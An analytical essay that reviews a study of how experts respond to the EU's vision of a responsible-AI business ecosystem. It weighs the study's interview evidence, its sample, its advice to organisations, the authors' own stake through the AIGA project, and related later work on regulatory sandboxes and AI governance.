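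Sociologists have long disagreed about how much interviews reveal beyond the interview itself. In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), Jerolmack and Khan argue that what people say is often a poor predictor of what they do, and they call inferring behavior from statements the "attitudinal fallacy". Tavory is less pessimistic in *Interviews and Inference* (2020), and thinks interviews can reveal the ideas and stories people have available, even if they express them somewhat differently elsewhere. Tavory also helped develop abductive analysis, the method Minkkinen and colleagues used, in which researchers go back and forth between theory and data.

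Tavory also argues that talk can have effects even when it predicts behaviour badly. In a study from 1934, Richard LaPiere visited 251 hotels, restaurants and camping sites across the US with a Chinese couple, and all but one accepted them. When LaPiere later asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, more than 90% said no. Tavory points out that a Chinese couple who heard these answers would probably have stayed away, even from businesses that would have accepted them.

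For this to happen, the couple has to hear the answers. Tavory concludes that the more public a statement is, the more likely it is to influence what others do. On this view, the consultants in the study might well do expectation work when they tell clients that EU regulation will create a market, because clients can act on the advice. The same remark in an anonymous interview shows that the consultant has the idea, but not that they use it to influence anyone.

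Public statements were also available to study. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 papers written in response to the draft AI Act and found competing visions of AI and of how far the law should guide it. The writers knew which text they were answering and presumably wanted to change it, so it is much easier to call what they did purposive. But staff may admit doubts to an interviewer that their organisation would not put in writing.

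Researchers can also ask people about expectations directly. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 experts on European AI policy in two rounds in 2024. In the first round, they asked how likely and how desirable certain developments were, such as the EU establishing citizen panels on AI. The experts tended to consider desirable policies, such as greater citizen participation, less likely.

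Minkkinen and colleagues' types do not separate judgements of likelihood from judgements of desirability. One expert might want Europe to lead but doubt that it will, while another expects it to lead but would rather it didn't. Both depart from the EU's picture. The EU could win over the first by showing progress, but that would worry the second. Asking about likelihood and desirability separately would have revealed the difference. The drawback is that people can rate a statement they have never thought about, whereas the experts in the interviews raised the expectations themselves.

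Minkkinen and colleagues admit that they did not study the EU's frame after the experts had responded to it, so they cannot say whether the responses changed it. They say they were interested in the types themselves and the positions people take towards a frame. The interviews are good evidence that experts can respond to a similar idea in recognisably different ways, even if some of the boundaries between types are blurred. The paper's title suggests that the experts were also shaping an ecosystem, but the interviews are weak evidence for that.

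### Who is missing?

The interviewee profiles include no EU officials, regulators or campaign groups, and nobody interviewed as a buyer of AI or as someone affected by its decisions. Yet Minkkinen and colleagues count organisations that use AI and individual users as members of the ecosystem. Ojanen and colleagues did recruit five policymakers from the Commission and the European Parliament in each round, along with seven people from NGOs and think tanks. They invited 203 experts in all, but only two respondents came from industry in the first round and one in the second.

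The sample also makes it hard to compare groups. All three developers were in Germany, so a difference between the German and Finnish interviewees might reflect occupation rather than country.

Minkkinen and colleagues chose people for their expertise in responsible AI, and such people are likely to care about it. This may explain why none of the five types is outright rejection. A company could find the EU's vision coherent and realistic but oppose it because it would cost too much. That response would not fit scrutinizing, and it would fit rooting only if the company presented the cost as a reason to adjust the vision, even though it wanted the vision dropped.

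## What do the authors advise ecosystem builders, and has it been borne out?

Minkkinen and colleagues end their paper with four pieces of advice for organisations working out an AI strategy. They first suggest that organisations that use AI without developing it start on responsible AI early and become "champions", even though the resources it takes and the changing rules may tempt them to wait. An early adopter that goes beyond the legal minimum can earn a good reputation, form partnerships that save money and produce systems suited to its needs, and learn by experimenting before others do.

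Second, they suggest treating the ecosystem as a "first port of call", where an organisation can find guidance, negotiate contracts, arrange audits or get help building a system. This follows from their view of the ecosystem as a layer between regulation and daily practice. They expect this role to become more obvious if local centres emerge as the ecosystem's recognisable "faces".

Third, organisations can use the map of the EU's four expectations to decide which to respond to first, and people who design ecosystems can use it to examine their own expectations. One of the 15 interviewees, a consultant at a large accounting firm, called visualizing an ecosystem "the most important step" in creating it.

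The fourth piece of advice is to treat the five types of expectation work as strategic options.

### One company and a new rule

Suppose the EU proposes that any company using software to rank job applicants must have it tested for bias every year. A retailer that buys such software could respond in any of the five ways.

To reproduce the EU's vision, the retailer would tell its staff and customers that regular testing makes hiring fair and trustworthy, which costs little and commits it to little. To translate the vision, it would agree with the vendor on who supplies the data, who pays for the test and what happens if the software fails, and perhaps offer the contract to other retailers as a template. To extend the vision, it could argue for something the proposal leaves out, such as giving applicants a say in what counts as a fair ranking.

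A retailer that preferred scrutinizing would ask officials what they mean by "bias". Software that selects men and women at equal rates may still make more mistakes about women, so it could pass one test and fail another. If the retailer chose rooting, it would point out that it hires only thirty managers a year, too few for a reliable annual test, and ask for a rule that allows for this.

The retailer could combine several of these responses. Minkkinen and colleagues do not say when each one works best, though here a question about definitions is clearly more useful before the rule is final. Their types also do not distinguish honest objections from convenient ones, and the point about small numbers may be both true and a way to escape the test. The authors warn that when organisations use expectation work to serve their own interests, the resulting tensions may undermine efforts to design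 an ecosystem.

### Does it pay to start early?

The study measured none of the promised benefits. The authors say their findings suggest adopting early, but they did not follow any company that did so or compare it with one that waited. Some interviewees doubted the business case. The Finnish legal expert also doubted that many organisations would need the network so much "that they would need to invest in it", which challenges the advice to use the ecosystem as a first port of call. The authors list the remark as an example of rooting but do not address it in their advice.

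A company gains a reputation for responsible AI only if customers or investors notice. In the University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Is Deciding for Us* (2022), Mika Viljanen, who worked with Mäntymäki and Minkkinen on AIGA, warned that customers "can easily vote with their feet" if a company's AI turns out to discriminate. This risk gives companies a reason to avoid a scandal, but it is weaker evidence that customers reward them for doing more than the law requires. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022), a paper on how organisations can govern AI, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues reported that they could find no studies of stakeholders' awareness of AI governance, and that investors' awareness was still limited. Mäntymäki expected investors and consumers to become more interested as they came to understand AI better, so in 2022 the reputational benefit was mostly a prediction.

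The evidence since then is mixed. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a study for the UK research programme BRAID, Tollon and Vallor (2025) argue that the commercial arrival of large language models in 2022 weakened the business incentives for responsible AI. They note that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter/X have disbanded responsible-AI teams, although Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. These companies develop AI, whereas Minkkinen and colleagues were advising companies that only use it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, more organisations are adopting responsible-AI policies, but progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

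None of this shows whether early adopters ended up better off. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules could be evidence for or against adopting early. A company that prepared for the original date spent money sooner than it had to, but it has also had longer to learn.

### AIGA as an attempt to build an ecosystem

Mäntymäki was trying to help build a responsible-AI ecosystem during the research. AIGA's budget was about €4.5 million according to the University of Turku's funding announcement, *DES Led Consortium Receives Major Research Funding for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, and about €4.25 million according to its project page, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022*. Neither source explains the difference. The partners included the universities of Turku and Helsinki, the Finnish Tax Administration, and a changing group of companies including Solita,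 Siili Solutions and DAIN Studios. The bank OP Financial Group had joined by April 2022.

The project aimed to develop governance practices that help organisations use AI responsibly. It also aimed to find out how to turn those practices into products and services, and what kind of business ecosystem could emerge around them. The project team thought it "evident" that a significant European market would emerge in the near future, and that Finland could benefit by moving early. In the funding announcement, Mäntymäki spoke of "the business ecosystem emerging around responsible AI", and Teemu Birkstedt, a professor of practice, predicted that EU-wide pressure for transparency would create a market.

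In April 2022, the month after the journal accepted the study, Mäntymäki said in a university article that AI in Europe rests strongly on values such as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, and that Finnish companies wanted to make decisions with AI as responsibly as possible. Minkkinen said that fairness "should not be viewed as an opposite of making profit". The researchers had already tested some of their tools with OP and the Tax Administration. They hoped that Finland would have a business ecosystem for responsible AI "in about five years' time", in which consulting firms could carry out audits, for instance. That would be spring 2027, so it is slightly too early to say whether they have succeeded.

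These statements seem to fit the paper's definition of expectation work, since AIGA set out to help create a market and its leaders publicly described a future in which that market exists. Mäntymäki's remark about European values could count as reproducing, and the idea of audits by consulting firms as translating. The authors do not apply these types to themselves, so this is an inference, but it fits their view of expectation work as reflexive.

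On this reading, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki were participants with a stake in the outcome as well as observers. A project that aims to bring AI governance services to market benefits if organisations follow the advice to join early. The paper discloses AIGA's funding and declares no conflict of interest. Having a stake does not make the advice wrong, and working with companies may even have improved it. But evidence that early adoption benefits organisations would be more convincing if it came from outside the project. If the hoped-for market does appear, it will also be hard to tell how far AIGA's members foresaw it and how far they helped to create it.

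### The ecosystem in the team's later work

AIGA's final roadmap, *Roadmap to competitive and socially responsible artificial intelligence*, appeared in February 2023. Minkkinen (2023), writing with the project consortium, names business ecosystems as one of six drivers of this kind of AI, with others including technical standards, stakeholder pressure, and the potential and challenges of commercialisation. The team still thought ecosystems mattered but considered their future unsettled, and the roadmap lists that future among five areas that need more research.

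The ecosystem has a smaller role in the "hourglass model", which Mäntymäki and colleagues developed with AIGA's industry partners to help organisations put ethical principles into practice. The top of the hourglass is the organisation's environment, made up of laws, ethical guidelines and pressure from stakeholders. In the narrow middle, managers turn these demands into a strategy and values. At the bottom, developers and others apply the strategy and values to each AI system through more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring data quality and naming someone responsible for an algorithm. For example, a law against discrimination might lead a bank's managers to decide how much risk they will accept, and its developers to check the loan software for unfair results.

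Mäntymäki and colleagues cite the expectation-work study to support the claim that most organisations cannot solve complex AI governance problems alone and need to understand their part in an ecosystem. But their hourglass model has no separate layer for the ecosystem. In the earlier study, the ecosystem connected regulation with companies, while in the hourglass model the organisation makes most of that connection itself. The model also includes an upward arrow for an organisation's attempts to influence its stakeholders and the rules. The five types of expectation work could describe these attempts, though the paper does not use them for this. Mäntymäki and colleagues tested the model with a large Finnish financial company, but their paper does not report how the company's AI systems changed as a result.

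Mäntymäki's more recent work looks at what happens inside organisations. In *AI Governance as a Mediator Between Institutional Pressures and Workplace Use* (2025), Pervez, Minkkinen, Mäntymäki and a fourth author draw on institutional theory to distinguish three kinds of outside pressure, which are coercive (such as laws), normative (such as professional standards) and mimetic (the urge to copy other organisations). They propose that all three affect how professionals use generative AI, both directly and through governance practices such as transparency, ethical safeguards and monitoring.

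This brings in the daily use of technology, which the framework for the EU documents largely left out. But the study offers a conceptual framework, and Pervez and colleagues do not report testing it on workplace data. The role of governance in it is also unclear. They call governance a mediator, which would mean that it passes an effect on, as when a new law leads a bank to write rules for chatbots and those rules change what staff do. Yet they also say that governance may strengthen or weaken the effect of outside pressure, which is a different claim and would need a different test.

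### A port of call created by law

Regulatory sandboxes come close to the "first port of call" that Minkkinen and colleagues imagined. A sandbox is a controlled environment where a company can develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one, according to the *Project Overview* of EUSAiR, an EU-funded project to help countries do this. Cineca, an Italian computing centre, lists the project's dates as December 2024 to the end of November 2026.

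An Italian research centre led the project, and the University of Turku was one of several academic partners (ALLAI, *EUSAiR*, 2025). Turku contributed to the work on legal requirements, and EUSAiR's *University of Turku (UTU)* credits the team at the university's business school with a practical framework for responsible AI that complies with the AI Act. This does not show that Mäntymäki himself took part. Two other Turku researchers, Seppo Heikura and Jukka Heikkilä, co-wrote a legal article on the subject (Jokinen, Lagstedt and colleagues, *Developing Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026).

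The European Commission's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes* describes pilots that EUSAiR ran from October 2025 to April 2026, in which AI providers and regulators could test real cases against the Act. The pilots support the idea that companies need somewhere to take their questions. They give weaker support to the idea that a network with nobody in charge will provide it, because the law required this service and the EU paid for much of the preparation. Comparing companies that joined the pilots with similar ones that did not would fairly test the promised learning advantage.

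### Who builds the ecosystem, and who is left out?

Tollon and Vallor also describe responsible AI as an ecosystem, but they start from its history. They trace the label "Responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms began using it for their own research programmes. Academics, governments and campaign groups later gave it other meanings. Like Minkkinen and colleagues, Tollon and Vallor find many overlapping communities, none of which represents the whole.

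They are more concerned about who is missing. They think responsible AI has to include the people AI affects, even those who never use it, at every stage from the first idea to monitoring after release. They also think the field has neglected artists. For example, they say no company's principles made the release of generative AI serve the interests of artists, designers and writers. BRAID funds a project that will work with musicians on tools to help them receive credit and payment for live performances.

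A Finnish case shows why people affected by automated decisions may need something other than a business network. According to the University of Turku, a man applied for credit in 2015 and was refused. The company's automated method would have approved him if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. He complained first to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, a public body with the power to stop the company, and it banned the method in 2018. An ecosystem of auditors might have found the problem earlier, but only if the company had wanted to look for it.

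The two studies also imply different standards of success. Minkkinen and colleagues think an ecosystem forms around something of economic or social value, and AIGA hoped for a commercial market. Tollon and Vallor want an ecosystem that helps all the people and communities affected by AI to flourish. A thriving market for audits in which rejected applicants had no say would largely meet AIGA's commercial aim but fall short of BRAID's. Minkkinen and colleagues anticipated this difficulty by arguing that a frame partly defines the criteria by which people judge it. Some criteria can still be better than others, but an ecosystem's builders should say which ones they are using.

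Tollon and Vallor have a stake too, through BRAID, a £15.9 million programme to bring the arts and humanities into responsible AI. Their study concludes that the field needs more of both. Its first part is a historical and conceptual account, and they planned to hear directly from policymakers and practitioners in a second part.

### Has anyone else used the five types?

Other researchers cite the expectation-work study, but it is hard to find one who has used its five types to classify new statements. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *SCOR*, cite it to show that AI creates dependencies between many organisations and that general ethical guidelines give them too little practical help. They then propose a framework in which the members of an ecosystem sign a shared ethical charter, design systems with the people affected, submit to continuous oversight and adapt to changes in regulation.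 They do not mention expectation work, and they have no pilot data on whether their framework works.

The types might have helped them. One of their measures is the percentage of organisations that have endorsed the charter and built its principles into their internal policies. Endorsing a charter is close to reproducing, while writing it into policy is closer to translating. An organisation could easily endorse the charter without changing its policies, so counting the two separately would show whether the charter had changed anything beyond what organisations say.

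The original team does not seem to have studied the five types again either. The University of Turku's *Matti Mäntymäki* page lists publications from 2023 to 2026 on AI auditing, the ethics of generative AI and the development of machine-learning systems, but no second study with "expectation work" in its title. The suggestion that organisations can use the types as strategic options still rests on the original 15 interviews and the authors' reasoning.
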